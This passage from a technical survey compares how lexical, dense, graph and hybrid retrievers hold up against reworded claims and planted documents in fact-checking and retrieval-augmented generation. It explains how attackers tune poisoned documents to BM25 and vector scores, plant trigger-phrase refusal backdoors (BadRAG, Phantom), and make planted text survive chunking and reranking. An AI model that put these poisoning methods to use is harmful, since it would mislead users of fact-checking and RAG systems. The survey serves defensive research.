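Obfuscation caused the largest losses for both retrievers, averaging 54 points for BM25 and 44 for Contriever over the two datasets. It replaces specific terms with general ones, such as "Thanksgiving" with "holiday season". Some rewrites remove more detail. One FEVEROUS claim is that the eggs of the Malaysian plover take 50 days to incubate. The obfuscated version mentions only "the species" and a period of about a month and a half, so a person without context could not look it up either.

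The check on meaning would not have caught this. Leite and colleagues' annotator saw each rewrite next to the correct evidence, without the original claim, and judged whether the evidence settled it. With a page about the plover at hand, it is easy to tell which species the rewrite means. Of the 30 obfuscated claims in the sample, 28 passed. The check shows that the evidence still settles the claim, but it doesn't test whether the claim contains enough information to find that evidence. Some of the 44-point loss therefore comes from missing information, which no retriever could restore. Reported attack success rates have the same problem. *AtomEval* (2026), which re-examined rewriting attacks on fact verification, found that the usual rates can substantially overstate an attack's success because they count rewrites that changed what the claim asserts.

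A vague claim can still be a real attack, because readers on social media may know from a photograph or an earlier post which bird the author means, while the fact-checker receives only the sentence.

Better retrieval would not have stopped these rewrites from causing wrong verdicts. When Leite and colleagues gave a RoBERTa classifier the correct evidence, the blind attack still cut its accuracy from 94.3% to 76.4% on FEVER and from 89.4% to 72.6% on FEVEROUS. Most of the new errors were true claims that the classifier now called false. Of the false claims it had rejected in their original form, it accepted only 7% on FEVER and 4% on FEVEROUS after they were rewritten. Repetition hardly affected retrieval, but with the correct evidence supplied, it was the second most effective technique for getting the classifier to accept false claims.

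### Matching edited posts to published fact-checks

ClaimBuster's matcher looked for an existing fact-check of the same claim. *When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) compared BM25 with 11 embedding models, the networks that produce vectors for dense retrieval, on this task, using two sets of claims from social media. GPT-4o edited the claims in ways that users do, and a second GPT-4o step discarded edits to which the original fact-check no longer applied. The table shows changes in mean average precision on FactCheckTweet, which has about 60,000 fact-check articles. Mean average precision ranges from 0 to 100 and is higher when the right fact-checks are near the top of the list.

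| Edit | BM25 | all-mpnet-base-v2 | sentence-t5-large | NV-Embed-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All names replaced | −19.2 | −3.7 | −11.9 | −13.0 |
| Heaviest typos and slang | −11.9 | −11.2 | −7.6 | −3.0 |
| Heaviest rewrite by a language model | −2.1 | −9.2 | −6.1 | −2.6 |
| One negation added | +2.4 | −0.4 | −16.7 | +0.1 |
| All capitals | 0.0 | 0.0 | −6.2 | −1.1 |

Replacing names did the most harm to BM25, as the formula would predict. On the other dataset, CheckThat22, BM25 lost 12.4 points from this edit, while NV-Embed-v2, a retriever built from a 7-billion-parameter language model, lost only 0.3. But BM25 lost less from general rewriting by a language model than any of the three dense models in the table, though the difference from NV-Embed-v2 was only half a point. Some dense models also had weaknesses that BM25 does not share. Magomere and colleagues suggest that sentence-t5-large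 is sensitive to negation because its training data led it to place contradictory sentences far apart. This helps in judging whether two sentences agree, but is a problem in finding fact-checks, which often contradict the claims they address.

The small loss from general rewriting seems to conflict with CAMOUFLAGE, in which plain rewording overturned 95% of ClaimBuster's correct verdicts. Several differences between the tests could explain this. CAMOUFLAGE could try up to ten rewrites per claim and stopped when one worked. Magomere and colleagues gave their rewriting model the matching fact-check along with the claim, so it may have reused some of the fact-check's words. They attribute the small loss to the useful search terms that a rewrite adds. They also measured the order of a list, which always has a top entry, whereas a claim matcher such as ClaimBuster may return a verdict only if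 a match is close enough. A rewording could push every score below such a threshold while leaving the right article in first place. This makes it less likely that lexical ranking alone explains ClaimBuster's 97%.

A reranker, a slower model that reads the first 50 results and reorders them, helped in some cases. When names were replaced, it cut BM25's loss on CheckThat22 from 12.4 points to 3.2, but the loss on FactCheckTweet stayed at 19.1. A reranker cannot recover a fact-check that the first search did not place in those 50 results.

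### Splitting and editing the claim as a repair

When a claim has been reworded so that it no longer shares vocabulary with its evidence, rewriting it again might restore the match. *SUCEA* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attempts this without training a new model. A language model splits the claim into short statements and fills in missing subjects so that each makes sense on its own. The retriever searches for each statement, and the language model uses the retrieved passages to edit the statement, for instance by adding a missing name or date. The retriever then searches again with the edited statements. Finally, the language model chooses the best passages from all the results and judges the original claim against them.

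They tested it on 200 claims from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of claims that players of a game wrote to deceive each other. One such claim mentions the novel *Sons and Lovers* but leaves out its author, D. H. Lawrence, whose name would have led to the right passage. The corpus was Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages. Retrieval accuracy in the table is the share of claims with at least one correct passage among the first 3 or 10 retrieved.

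| System | Retrieval accuracy, top 3 | Retrieval accuracy, top 10 | Correct verdicts, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF alone | 11.0% | 23.5% | 61.5% |
| TF-IDF with SUCEA (GPT-4o-mini) | 20.5% | 33.5% | 68.5% |
| TF-IDF with SUCEA (Llama-3.1-70B) | 27.5% | 34.5% | 69.0% |
| Contriever alone | 28.5% | 47.5% | 65.5–67.5% |
| Contriever with SUCEA (GPT-4o-mini) | 39.5% | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Contriever with SUCEA (Llama-3.1-70B) | 40.5% | 51.0% | 73.5% |

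Without the repair, Contriever found evidence for twice as many claims as TF-IDF. The test did not include easier versions of these hard claims, and Contriever might have been well ahead on those too, so the gap does not measure the damage done by rewording.

Within the first ten passages, splitting and editing recovered 10 to 11 points for TF-IDF and 3.5 to 6.5 for Contriever. Even with these steps, TF-IDF found less evidence than Contriever did without them. It is less clear which retriever benefited more within the first three passages, where Contriever gained 11 to 12 points and TF-IDF gained 9.5 to 16.5. Verdicts improved by 7 to 8 points with either retriever, so the TF-IDF system with splitting and editing performed about as well as the Contriever system without them. With 200 claims, each of these verdict rates has a standard error of about 3 points.

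The editing step depends on the first search. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues had the language model edit the statements without the retrieved passages, TF-IDF's accuracy in the top ten was only 25.0% to 26.5%, slightly below the 26.0% to 28.5% it reached with no editing. Paraphrasing without evidence may replace a word that would have matched the right document. The first search can supply that document's words even if it finds only a related passage. The repair is therefore weakest when a claim is so vague that the first search returns nothing relevant.

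Editing can also introduce errors. In 50 cases where TF-IDF still failed, Liu, Zhao and colleagues found statements split so finely that they contained nothing searchable, and edits that added facts from the language model's memory or copied too much of the retrieved text. These mistakes can misdirect the search, but the final verdict is still on the original claim. The players wrote their claims before SUCEA existed, so the test does not show how well SUCEA would perform against someone who could adapt to it.

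Studies without adversarial inputs also suggest that rewriting a query helps word matching most. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (2026) found the largest gains with BM25, moderate gains with the dense retriever BGE and little benefit with a version of SPLADE, which already adds related words. The benefit also depends on what the rewriting restores. In *BiCon-Gate* (2026), a study of fact-checking in dialogue, light tidying of informal claims left retrieval almost unchanged. Replacing pronouns with what they referred to raised BM25's recall in the first 180 passages from 73.9% to 76.5%.

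Restating claims in a standard form before the search can also help a weak dense retriever. Magomere and colleagues used GPT-4o to do this for CheckThat22 claims with replaced names. The mean average precision of all-mpnet-base-v2 rose from 66 to 75, close to its score of 76 on the unedited claims. The larger NV-Embed-v2 scored 97 with or without the restatement. An operator can therefore use a larger retriever or add a language-model call for each claim, and may gain little from doing both.

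### How large the disadvantage is and when it disappears

The best available estimate for rewording alone comes from the blind attack by Leite and colleagues, in which BM25 lost 9.4 points more Recall@5 than Contriever on FEVER and 3.8 points more on FEVEROUS. They tested retrieval and verdicts separately, so we don't know how much of this extra loss would lead to wrong verdicts. The choice of retriever hardly mattered against an attacker who could pick the worst rewrite.

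The corpus can matter more than either figure. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) used unattacked claims to compare TF-IDF with AIC CTU and SANCTUARY, the two leading systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition, both of which use dense retrieval. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, TF-IDF had a Recall@5 of 21.7%, far below AIC CTU's 73.1%. On AVeriTeC, which uses documents from the open web, TF-IDF led with 12.6%, and the other two were both below 8%. An operator who replaced TF-IDF with one of those systems to resist rewording could therefore lose evidence for ordinary claims.

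Even on SciFact, TF-IDF often found the right paper but ranked it too low. Its recall rose to 80.5% in the first 20 results, above both dense systems. Passing more documents to the generator may therefore offset some of the damage when a rewrite has pushed the evidence down a few places, though it also adds more irrelevant text. It is unlikely to help when the rewrite has removed the name that identifies the subject. The oracle attack left recall close to zero at every cut-off Leite and colleagues tested, from 3 pages to 10.

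Learned sparse retrievers such as SPLADE are also sensitive to rewording. Prajapati and colleagues had a language model rewrite 50 expert queries about COVID-19 research in three styles, with no intention to mislead. A conversational style lowered SPLADE's ranking quality by 2.3% and that of the dense retriever BGE by 11.6%, while a more technical style lowered SPLADE's by 14.2% and BGE's by 9.9%. Short keyword queries slightly improved both. A hybrid of the two ranked results best in all three styles, although the technical style still lowered its ranking quality by 13.6%. With only 50 queries on one subject and no BM25 baseline, the study is too limited to rank the designs, but it suggests that which retriever is more robust depends on how the attacker rewords the claim.

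## Planted documents: lexical, dense, graph and hybrid retrieval compared

No type of retriever is weakest against every attack. BM25 is weak against rewording because it relies on matching words, but an attacker who plants a document can include the matching words, so this weakness does not predict how BM25 will do against planted documents. In the one large experiment that ran lexical, dense and graph retrieval against the same planted documents, BM25 did worst, but the researchers had written those documents to share words with the question. Results were different for documents tuned to a vector model. In a collection of posts from a computer-security forum, 19 of 50 attempts succeeded against pure vector search, and none succeeded once BM25 contributed to the ranking. On Wikipedia, every attempt succeeded with or without BM25.

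### What a planted document needs in order to rank

Under BM25, a planted document must contain the words of the question, especially the rare ones, to rank highly. In the invented corpus of 1,000 health articles, the article that refutes "Zinc cures colds" is eight words long, contains each of the three query words once, and scores 4.16. If an attacker adds an article of the same length that contains each query word twice, each word contributes 2/(2 + 1.2) = 0.625 of its IDF weight instead of 0.455, and the new article ranks first with a score of 5.7. (This ignores the small effect of the added article on the weights.) Repeating the words further cannot raise the score above 9.16, the sum of the three weights.

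The attacker doesn't need access to the retriever for this, but does need to guess how people will phrase the question. If a user asks whether "Zn tablets put an end to a winter cold", the question shares only the word *cold* with the planted article. This vocabulary mismatch lowers the planted article's rank, just as it lowered the genuine one's.

Under dense retrieval, a planted document needs a vector close to the query's. Text that restates the question usually has a similar vector, so a document written for BM25 may also do well. An attacker who has the retriever's weights, or those of a similar model, can calculate which word changes would move the document's vector closer to the query's. The resulting document can score as very similar to the query while containing few of its words.

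*On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval for medical question answering across 225 combinations of corpus, retriever, query and inserted information. Retrieval was vulnerable to documents carrying many kinds of content, including personal data. These documents came up for any user who entered the attacker's chosen query. The content the attacker added shifted the document's vector, but the shift tended to follow a pattern that kept the vector's similarity to the query high.

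An invented two-dimensional example shows how that can happen. The query and the document both start with the vector (1, 0), and the false content moves the document's vector at a right angle to the query, by (0, 0.5), to (1, 0.5). The dot product with the query is still 1, and the cosine falls only to 0.89. If genuine articles on the subject have cosines of about 0.8, the planted one still ranks first. Xian and colleagues built a detector around the pattern they found and report excellent detection rates in nearly all cases.

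Graph retrieval ranks documents by their connections. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, describe several such systems. One of them, HippoRAG 2, uses a language model to extract facts from every passage and joins them into a graph. It then matches the query to facts in that graph and runs Personalized PageRank, an algorithm that simulates a walker who follows links at random and keeps returning to the places that match the query. In its standard form,

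$$\pi = (1-c)\,s + c\,P\,\pi$$

where $\pi$ is the share of time the walker spends at each node, $s$ the distribution of starting points, $P$ the probabilities of moving along each link and $c$ the chance of walking on instead of starting again. Passages where the walker spends more time rank higher.

In the invented corpus, 10 articles mention zinc and 200 mention colds. A planted article that mentions both raises these counts to 11 and 201. A one-step version of such a walk starts from *zinc* half the time and from *cold* the other half, then moves to a linked article at random. It reaches the planted article with a probability of 0.5/11 + 0.5/201, or 4.8%. The genuine article about zinc and colds has the same probability, and an article about colds alone has 0.25%. So a planted document needs to mention the right entities in a form that the extraction step picks up. Repeating them doesn't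 raise the probability in this simple version. To outrank the genuine article, the planted one would need further links to parts of the graph that the walk visits often.

### Dot product against cosine

Dense retrievers compare the query's vector with each document's vector by cosine or by dot product. Cosine depends only on how closely the vectors match in direction, while the dot product also rises with the length of the document's vector, which gives an attacker a second way to raise a planted document's score.

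In the earlier example, a query at (0.6, 0.8) and a genuine passage at (0.8, 0.6) scored 0.96 by both cosine similarity and dot product. A planted passage at (0, 1.5) points further away from the query, so its cosine similarity is 0.8 and it ranks below the genuine passage. By dot product it scores 1.2 and ranks above the genuine passage, because its vector is longer. The attacker cannot set a vector's length directly, since the encoder computes it from the text, and some encoders make every vector the same length.

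Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried 13 attacks with both measures, using Contriever as the retriever and GPT-4o-mini as the generator. They ran the attacks on Natural Questions and on two versions of it enlarged with a medium or large number of texts containing the correct answers. The table gives the success rates of six of the attacks over 100 target questions.

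| Attack | Original: cosine | Original: dot | Medium: cosine | Medium: dot | Large: cosine | Large: dot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the retriever | 61% | 63% | 13% | 18% | 3% | 1% |
| Prompt injection, with access | 98% | 98% | 16% | 38% | 9% | 28% |
| AGGD, with access | 55% | 59% | 5% | 18% | 3% | 11% |
| CorruptRAG-AS, without access | 90% | 93% | 13% | 46% | 0% | 21% |
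| BadRAG, with access | 35% | 81% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Phantom, with access | 0% | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

BadRAG and Phantom try to make the system refuse every question that contains a trigger phrase, and the results of both depended heavily on the similarity measure. The benchmark also has seven attacks that push a chosen wrong answer. On the original dataset, changing the measure moved none of their results by more than four points. These attacks had little left to gain, because most of the questions have only one correct text among the top five when there is no attack, so planted texts easily fill the other places whichever measure is used. When planted texts had to compete with many correct ones, more of them usually got through with the dot product.

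Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger space in which an attacker can optimise, and say the gap is widest for attackers with access to the retriever. That fits Phantom and the prompt injection but not CorruptRAG-AS, which does not use the retriever and still gained 33 points on the medium dataset. Its texts may happen to have long vectors. Switching to cosine therefore looks like a simple precaution, although Zhang and colleagues do not report how it affects ordinary retrieval.

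### The same attack on BM25, dense and graph retrieval

The broadest comparison of retriever types comes from Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*. They tested all 432 combinations of two datasets, three retrievers, three retrieval depths, three database arrangements, two chunk sizes, two chunk overlaps and two generators. The retrievers were BM25, the dense model BGE and a graph-based method that follows connections between related documents. The questions came in 100 similar pairs, each with one question from HotpotQA, where an answer needs several documents, and one from MS MARCO, a set of web search questions.

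For every question, the researchers generated a wrong answer and a short, encyclopedic-sounding passage promoting it. They then measured how often a planted passage appeared among the top $k$ results, called exposure here, and whether the generator gave the attacker's answer, the correct answer or none.

A linear regression separated the contribution of each design choice. Because every option appears equally often with every other, each coefficient is an average difference. For example, the coefficient of −0.170 for graph retrieval means exposure was 17 percentage points lower than with BM25, averaged over everything else. Pereira and colleagues list only the five largest coefficients for each measure, so a dash in the table marks an effect too small to be listed.

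| Change in the design | Exposure | ASR | Correct answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph retrieval instead of BM25 | −0.170 | −0.143 | +0.065 | +0.078 |
| Dense retrieval instead of BM25 | −0.040 | −0.073 | +0.098 | −0.025 |
| MS MARCO instead of HotpotQA | −0.103 | – | – | – |
| Three documents instead of two | +0.042 | – | – | −0.039 |
| Five documents instead of two | +0.092 | – | – | −0.054 |
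| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | – | +0.169 | −0.088 | −0.080 |
| A second database | – | −0.044 | +0.060 | – |
| Planted passages in two databases instead of one | – | +0.062 | −0.066 | – |

Graph retrieval reduced attack success the most, by 14.3 percentage points, but more than half of that reduction came from withheld answers. Abstentions rose by 7.8 points and correct answers by 6.5. Dense retrieval reduced attack success by about half as much but raised correct answers by 9.8 points. On these figures, an operator who mostly wants to avoid planted falsehoods would choose graph retrieval, while one who needs answers would choose dense retrieval.

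The dense retriever also affected attack success more than it affected exposure. The difference must have come from the other documents it returned with the planted one, or from their order. In most settings, planted passages ranked lower under dense and graph retrieval than under BM25, and the better genuine evidence probably helped the generator answer correctly.

Pereira and colleagues also report that the margin between the best planted passage and the best genuine one shrank by 0.402 with dense retrieval and by 0.317 with the graph. These figures are hard to interpret because BM25 scores, unlike vector similarities, have no fixed upper limit, and the researchers do not mention putting the two on a common scale.

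The generator affected attack success more than the retriever did. The attack success rate was 16.9 percentage points higher with gpt-oss-120b than with Llama 4 Scout, because gpt-oss-120b withheld fewer answers and gave fewer correct ones.

The second database was a copy of the same collection. When it stayed clean, attack success fell by 4.4 points and the planted passages ranked 1.7 places lower on average. Some of the drop in rank may come from duplication, since a genuine passage that outranks a planted one can now appear above it twice. When the attacker poisoned both databases, attack success was 1.8 points higher than with a single poisoned database, so the protection came from having a source the attacker could not write to.

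### How far the result against BM25 carries

The retriever's effect on attack success differed greatly between the two datasets, which the averages do not show. In a further regression that allowed for combined effects, the combination of dataset and retriever had the greatest influence on attack success, with an average coefficient of 0.155. The gap between BM25 and another retriever therefore differed by roughly 15 points between the datasets, as much as the average effect of graph retrieval. The combination of dataset, retriever and depth came next, at 0.134. On HotpotQA, planted passages reached the top results under every retriever, and almost always did so at greater depths, but on MS MARCO the dense and graph retrievers kept many more of them out.

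The planted passages also suited BM25 unusually well. Pereira and colleagues deliberately opened each one with the question and then repeated its key terms, so that it would overlap with the query. This is a realistic attack, and Zou and colleagues used the question's text in much the same way. But such passages get nearly the highest score BM25 can award, and they do nothing in particular to exploit links in a graph. The finding that BM25 is most exposed therefore applies to documents written for word overlap. Even against these, the dense retriever's exposure was only four points lower.

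Pereira and colleagues also tested only one retriever of each type, and results can differ more between dense models than they did between retriever types in this experiment. Zhang and colleagues ran CorruptRAG-AS on their medium dataset with three dense models. The attack succeeded on 15% of questions with Contriever, 13% with ANCE and 66% with a version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO. On the original dataset, it succeeded on at least 90% with all three. A different dense model could therefore have changed the order of BM25 and dense retrieval in Pereira and colleagues' regression, and they report no confidence intervals to show how stable that order is across other questions.

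### Adding BM25 to a vector search

A planted document tuned to a vector model may share few words with the query, which suggests a simple defence: rank by both. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested this on 67,941 questions and answers from Security Stack Exchange, a forum about computer security. His hybrid retriever scores a document $d$ for a query $q$ as

$$\mathrm{score}(q,d) = \alpha\,\hat{v}(q,d) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{b}(q,d)$$

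where $\hat{v}$ is the vector similarity, $\hat{b}$ the BM25 score and $\alpha$ the weight of the vector part. Both scores are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each query. Otherwise BM25's larger numbers could dominate whatever the weight.

Suppose a planted document has the best vector score, 1, but a BM25 score of 0. If the vector score has a weight of $\alpha = 0.7$, the document's total is 0.70. A genuine document with a vector score of 0.7 and a BM25 score of 0.9 gets 0.49 + 0.27 = 0.76 and ranks higher. But if a planted document scores 1 on both parts, its total is 1 at every value of $\alpha$, and no genuine document can score higher.

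Thornton's attack plants two documents meant to work together. One mostly discusses legitimate topics, and the other carries the harmful instructions. He reports two main measures, co-retrieval and overall success. Co-retrieval means both documents reach the top results for the target query. Overall success also requires them to stay dormant, which he defines as appearing in the results for fewer than 30% of harmless queries.

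| Planted documents tuned to | Corpus | Ranking | Co-retrieval | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector score | Security forum, 67,941 documents | Vector only | 19 of 50 (38%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Vector score | Security forum, 67,941 documents | Hybrid, $\alpha$ = 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Both scores | Security forum, 2,000-document sample | Hybrid, $\alpha$ = 0.7 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
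| Both scores | Security forum, 2,000-document sample | Hybrid, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Both scores | Security forum, 2,000-document sample | Hybrid, $\alpha$ = 0.3 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 11 of 25 (44%) |
| Vector score | Wikipedia (FEVER), 2,000-document sample | Vector only or any hybrid | 25 of 25 (100%) | 0 of 25 |

According to the paper's summary, hybrid retrieval cut attack success from 38% to 0%, and an attacker who targeted both retrieval methods raised it again to 20–44%. These figures aren't comparable, because the 38% is co-retrieval and the 20–44% is overall success. Co-retrieval fell from 38% with vector search alone to 0% with hybrid retrieval, then rose to 100% when the attacker targeted both methods, while overall success went from 6% to 0% to 20–44%. On either measure, the attacker who knew about the hybrid ranking did better against it than the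 less informed attacker did against vector search alone.

Zero successes in 50 attempts is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in 50 independent attempts is $(1-p)^{50}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is 5.8%. The usual two-sided calculation gives an upper limit of 7.1%. The attack could therefore still work about once in 15 tries, and the limit would be higher if many of the attempts shared a target query and so were not independent. The result is easily enough to show that co-retrieval fell from 38%, but not that overall success fell, because a drop from 3 in 50 to 0 in 50 would happen by chance about one time in four. The limit also applies only to this attack, not to one written for both scores.

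The jump from 0% to 100% cannot be attributed entirely to the better attack either. Thornton tested the documents tuned to both scores on a sample 34 times smaller than the full forum, where far fewer genuine answers competed for the top places, and he does not report how documents tuned to the vector score alone would have done on that sample. In another test, he added query words and other keywords to the planted documents at five densities and tried each density with five hybrid weights. None of the 25 combinations achieved co-retrieval. This would be surprising if the documents lacked only word overlap. It suggests that adding words afterwards may spoil the vector match, so the attacker has to tune for both scores at once.

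On Wikipedia, hybrid retrieval returned the planted documents for every target query. The target queries were about computer security, and a general encyclopedia probably has few articles that match them in wording or meaning, so the planted documents had little competition on either score. They still failed on overall success because they were poorly concealed, also turning up for most harmless queries.

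Thornton's results don't support his recommendation to give the vector part no more than half of the weight. On the security forum, all three weights stopped the documents tuned to vectors. Documents tuned to both scores succeeded least often when the vector part had 70% of the weight, though the difference between 5 and 11 successes out of 25 could be due to chance. He also did not measure how the weights affect the quality of ordinary results.

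### Misleading documents that nobody planted

BM25 looks better in a study where the misleading documents were already part of the corpus. Wang and colleagues used a benchmark that imitates a fictional company's files, with 511,959 documents and 500 questions. They identified 326 traps for these questions, which are documents about the same subject as the correct one that give the wrong version, date or decision. They also varied the size of the collection from 1,144 documents upwards, always keeping the traps and the correct documents.

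On the full collection, BM25 scored 50.5 out of 100 for correct and complete answers, and dense retrieval with a small embedding model scored 29.9. HippoRAG 2 was too expensive to build at that size. On the largest collection where it ran, which had 131,876 documents, it scored 41.0 and BM25 scored 55.2. Wang and colleagues also tried rewording the questions, but only on two small collections, where BM25 still scored 10 to 12 points higher than the dense model.

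Their explanation is that the questions contain precise terms, such as names, that exact matching can use, while the traps are close in meaning, so retrievers that rank by meaning tend to select them. This is more persuasive because they took candidate traps from BM25's own top ten and from a dense reranking of BM25's top 200, so the traps were not documents that BM25 would obviously have missed.

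However, Wang and colleagues did not run the retrievers without the traps, so we can't tell how much of the gap the traps caused. In the smallest collection, BM25 was already 16.6 points ahead and had a recall of 90%, compared with 73%. A dense model that often misses the right document would score badly with or without traps. Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy rather than how often the system gave a trap's answer, and nobody had written the traps to rank highly. An attacker who knows a question's exact terms can put them in the planted document, as Pereira and colleagues did.

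### Retrieval depth

Passing more documents to the generator can recover evidence that was ranked lower because a claim was reworded, as TF-IDF's results on scientific claims suggested. It also lets in more planted documents. In the experiment by Pereira and colleagues, going from two documents to five raised exposure by 9.2 points. The average effect on attack success was 4.4 points or less, since it was too small to appear in their list, but it was often larger where the retriever was weak.

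Deeper retrieval can also bring in correct texts, and whether they counter the planted ones depends on how many the corpus holds. Zhang and colleagues varied the retrieval depth from 5 to 30. On the original Natural Questions, most attacks remained highly effective at every depth because the additional texts were mostly irrelevant. On the enlarged datasets, deeper retrieval returned more planted texts but also more correct ones, so attacks generally did not succeed more often. The exceptions were the two CorruptRAG attacks, which succeeded more often at greater depths on the medium dataset.

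In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) measured what share of the sentences retrieved by dense-retrieval fact-checkers were planted. They added five false sentences per claim to two datasets and searched with two embedding models, nomic and Qwen. The table gives the results, which come from a single run.

| Dataset and model | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
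|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR-RAW, nomic | 16.7% | 23.6% | 33.0% |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 17.4% | 25.1% | 35.2% |
| RAWFC, nomic | 15.7% | 9.9% | 6.8% |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 8.1% | 11.6% | 17.4% |

On LIAR-RAW, claims had an average of 0.5 planted sentences in the top three results and more than three in the top ten. Most of the false sentences ranked just below the best genuine evidence, so a shallow search would have missed them. Retrieving more results can reduce the share of planted text but never removes a planted document. On RAWFC with nomic, the share fell with depth, but the number of planted sentences still rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7 per claim.

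These shares measure exposure and cannot be converted directly into rates of wrong verdicts. Qazi and colleagues planted the sentences only in the verdict model's training evidence and tested the model on clean evidence. The drop they report in verdict quality, up to 47% in relative terms, is therefore an effect of contaminated training.

### Chunking and reranking

Most attack studies treat each planted document as one unit that the retriever either returns or does not. Many working systems instead split documents into chunks, retrieve chunks and choose among them with a reranker. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two designs, using only dense retrievers. It tests three existing attacks and a new one, CRCP, designed to survive chunking and reranking. The figures are attack success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o as the generator.

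| Attack | Retriever alone | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the retriever | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| CRCP | 92.8% | 92.2% |

Chunking can separate the part of a planted document that matches the question from the part that states the false answer. To measure this effect, Nie and colleagues divided the best chunk's similarity to the query by the whole document's similarity to it. For the three existing attacks, the median ratio was about 0.3 with chunks of 128 characters (about twenty words) and about 0.7 with chunks of 512. In their tests, chunks reliably survived reranking when the ratio was around 0.7 or higher. CRCP's documents kept a ratio of 0.81 even with the smallest chunks.

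The reranker adds a different obstacle because it reads the query and the chunk together and gives high scores to passages that answer the question clearly. Text that only has a suitable vector can therefore drop in the ranking. The main comparison turned on chunking and reranking together, so it does not show which had more effect. Tests of CRCP with parts removed provide some evidence. Its success rate fell from 92% to 56% without the part aimed at the reranker, and to 14%, about the same as PoisonedRAG's, with only the part aimed at the retriever.

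Pereira and colleagues found that chunking made no consistent difference, which seems to contradict this. But their chunks were 512 or 768 tokens long, several times the length of the longest that Nie and colleagues used. Each planted text was a single paragraph, so it probably fitted into one chunk in every configuration and was not split when the chunk size changed.

Success rates measured without these steps are therefore higher than older attacks would achieve against a system that has them. The protection lasts only until an attacker writes documents for the full pipeline. CRCP is designed for an attacker who does not know the exact chunk size and uses openly available models of the same family as the target's. This requires little of an attacker when many systems use the same few open retrievers and rerankers.

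### Whether any type is weakest regardless of the attack

BM25 is not the weakest design in general, because its vulnerability depends on how the attacker wrote the documents. It was the most exposed of three retrievers when the passages were full of the question's words. When the documents were instead tuned to a vector model, giving BM25 a 30% share of the combined score was enough to keep all 50 pairs out of the security forum's top results. Thornton did not test BM25 alone, but it would very likely have kept those documents out too, since its score pushed them down.

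Graph retrieval has the best results against planted text, but they come from one experiment whose attack was not designed to exploit the graph. Hybrid retrieval requires the attacker to satisfy two conditions at once, and Thornton's last experiment on the security forum shows that an attacker can do this.

An operator's risk depends partly on what a likely attacker knows. Anyone can guess the words of a question, so a system that relies on BM25 alone is open to attackers with no technical skill. To tune a document to a vector model, an attacker needs that model or a close substitute. Thornton tried three attacks on a security company's collection of 156,777 documents. All three failed when he used documents prepared for a different corpus and embedding model, but the planted documents ranked first or second when he prepared them with the model the system used. Three cases are weak evidence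 that vector search is harder to attack when outsiders do not know which model it uses.

The supply of genuine documents can matter more than any of these choices. As Zhang and colleagues added correct texts to the corpus, with Contriever and cosine similarity unchanged, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 61% to 13% and then to 3%. No change of retriever type in the experiment by Pereira and colleagues had nearly as large an effect. An operator cannot always add such texts, especially on obscure or very recent subjects, where a planted document may be the only one that addresses the question.

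## From one retrieval pass to a search loop: what coupling does to planted documents

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026), the one study that compared the designs directly, found that letting the model search again after reading made a single planted document about half as effective. With one false document planted per question, the attack succeeded on 82% of questions against a system that searched once and on 44% against an agent that could keep searching. It succeeded on only 24% against a system that examined text by writing code, but that system had about 260 times as many passages to draw on, so the result does not show how much the model's extra control over its search helped. Other designs take the opposite approach and keep the documents separate while the model reads them. These designs can guarantee some resistance if the planted documents are few and the genuine evidence is plentiful.

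### Degrees of coupling

In the loosest design, the system searches once with the user's own words and the generator reads the results. Nothing the generator reads can change what it receives. In a slightly tighter design, a language model writes the query first. Magomere and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o restate claims before searching. The model influences the search, but it has not yet read any documents, so a planted one cannot affect the query.

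In a search loop, the model reads the results and decides whether to search again and for what. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of such systems, describe the loop with a memory $\mathcal{M}_t$ that starts with the user's question. At each step $t$, the model chooses an action $a_t$, which can be a search, a step of reasoning, the use of another tool or the decision to stop. If it searches, the system adds the returned text $o_t$ to the memory:

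$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \mathcal{M}_t), \qquad \mathcal{M}_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}_t \cup \{o_t\}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's policy, the probability that it picks each action given the memory so far. Because every choice depends on the memory, a planted document that enters at one step can influence all later queries and the decision to stop. Mishra and colleagues call a system agentic only if the model makes these choices itself. Some earlier iterative systems searched by a fixed rule, such as once every set number of words of output.

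A recursive language model has even more control over what it reads. The system loads a large body of text into a programming environment, and the model writes code to search, filter and compare passages. It can also call itself on selected parts. An ordinary retriever may still choose the body of text beforehand, as it did in Korn's test, so the model has more control over reading than over searching.

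Coupling describes what happens when the system runs. It is separate from joint training, in which developers adjust the retriever and the generator together. Lewis and colleagues trained their query encoder jointly with the generator, yet their system searched only once per input. Korn's agent combined a ready-made retriever with a ready-made language model and could search any number of times. Another design, KBLaM, has no retriever and feeds the knowledge base into the model's attention layers as vectors.

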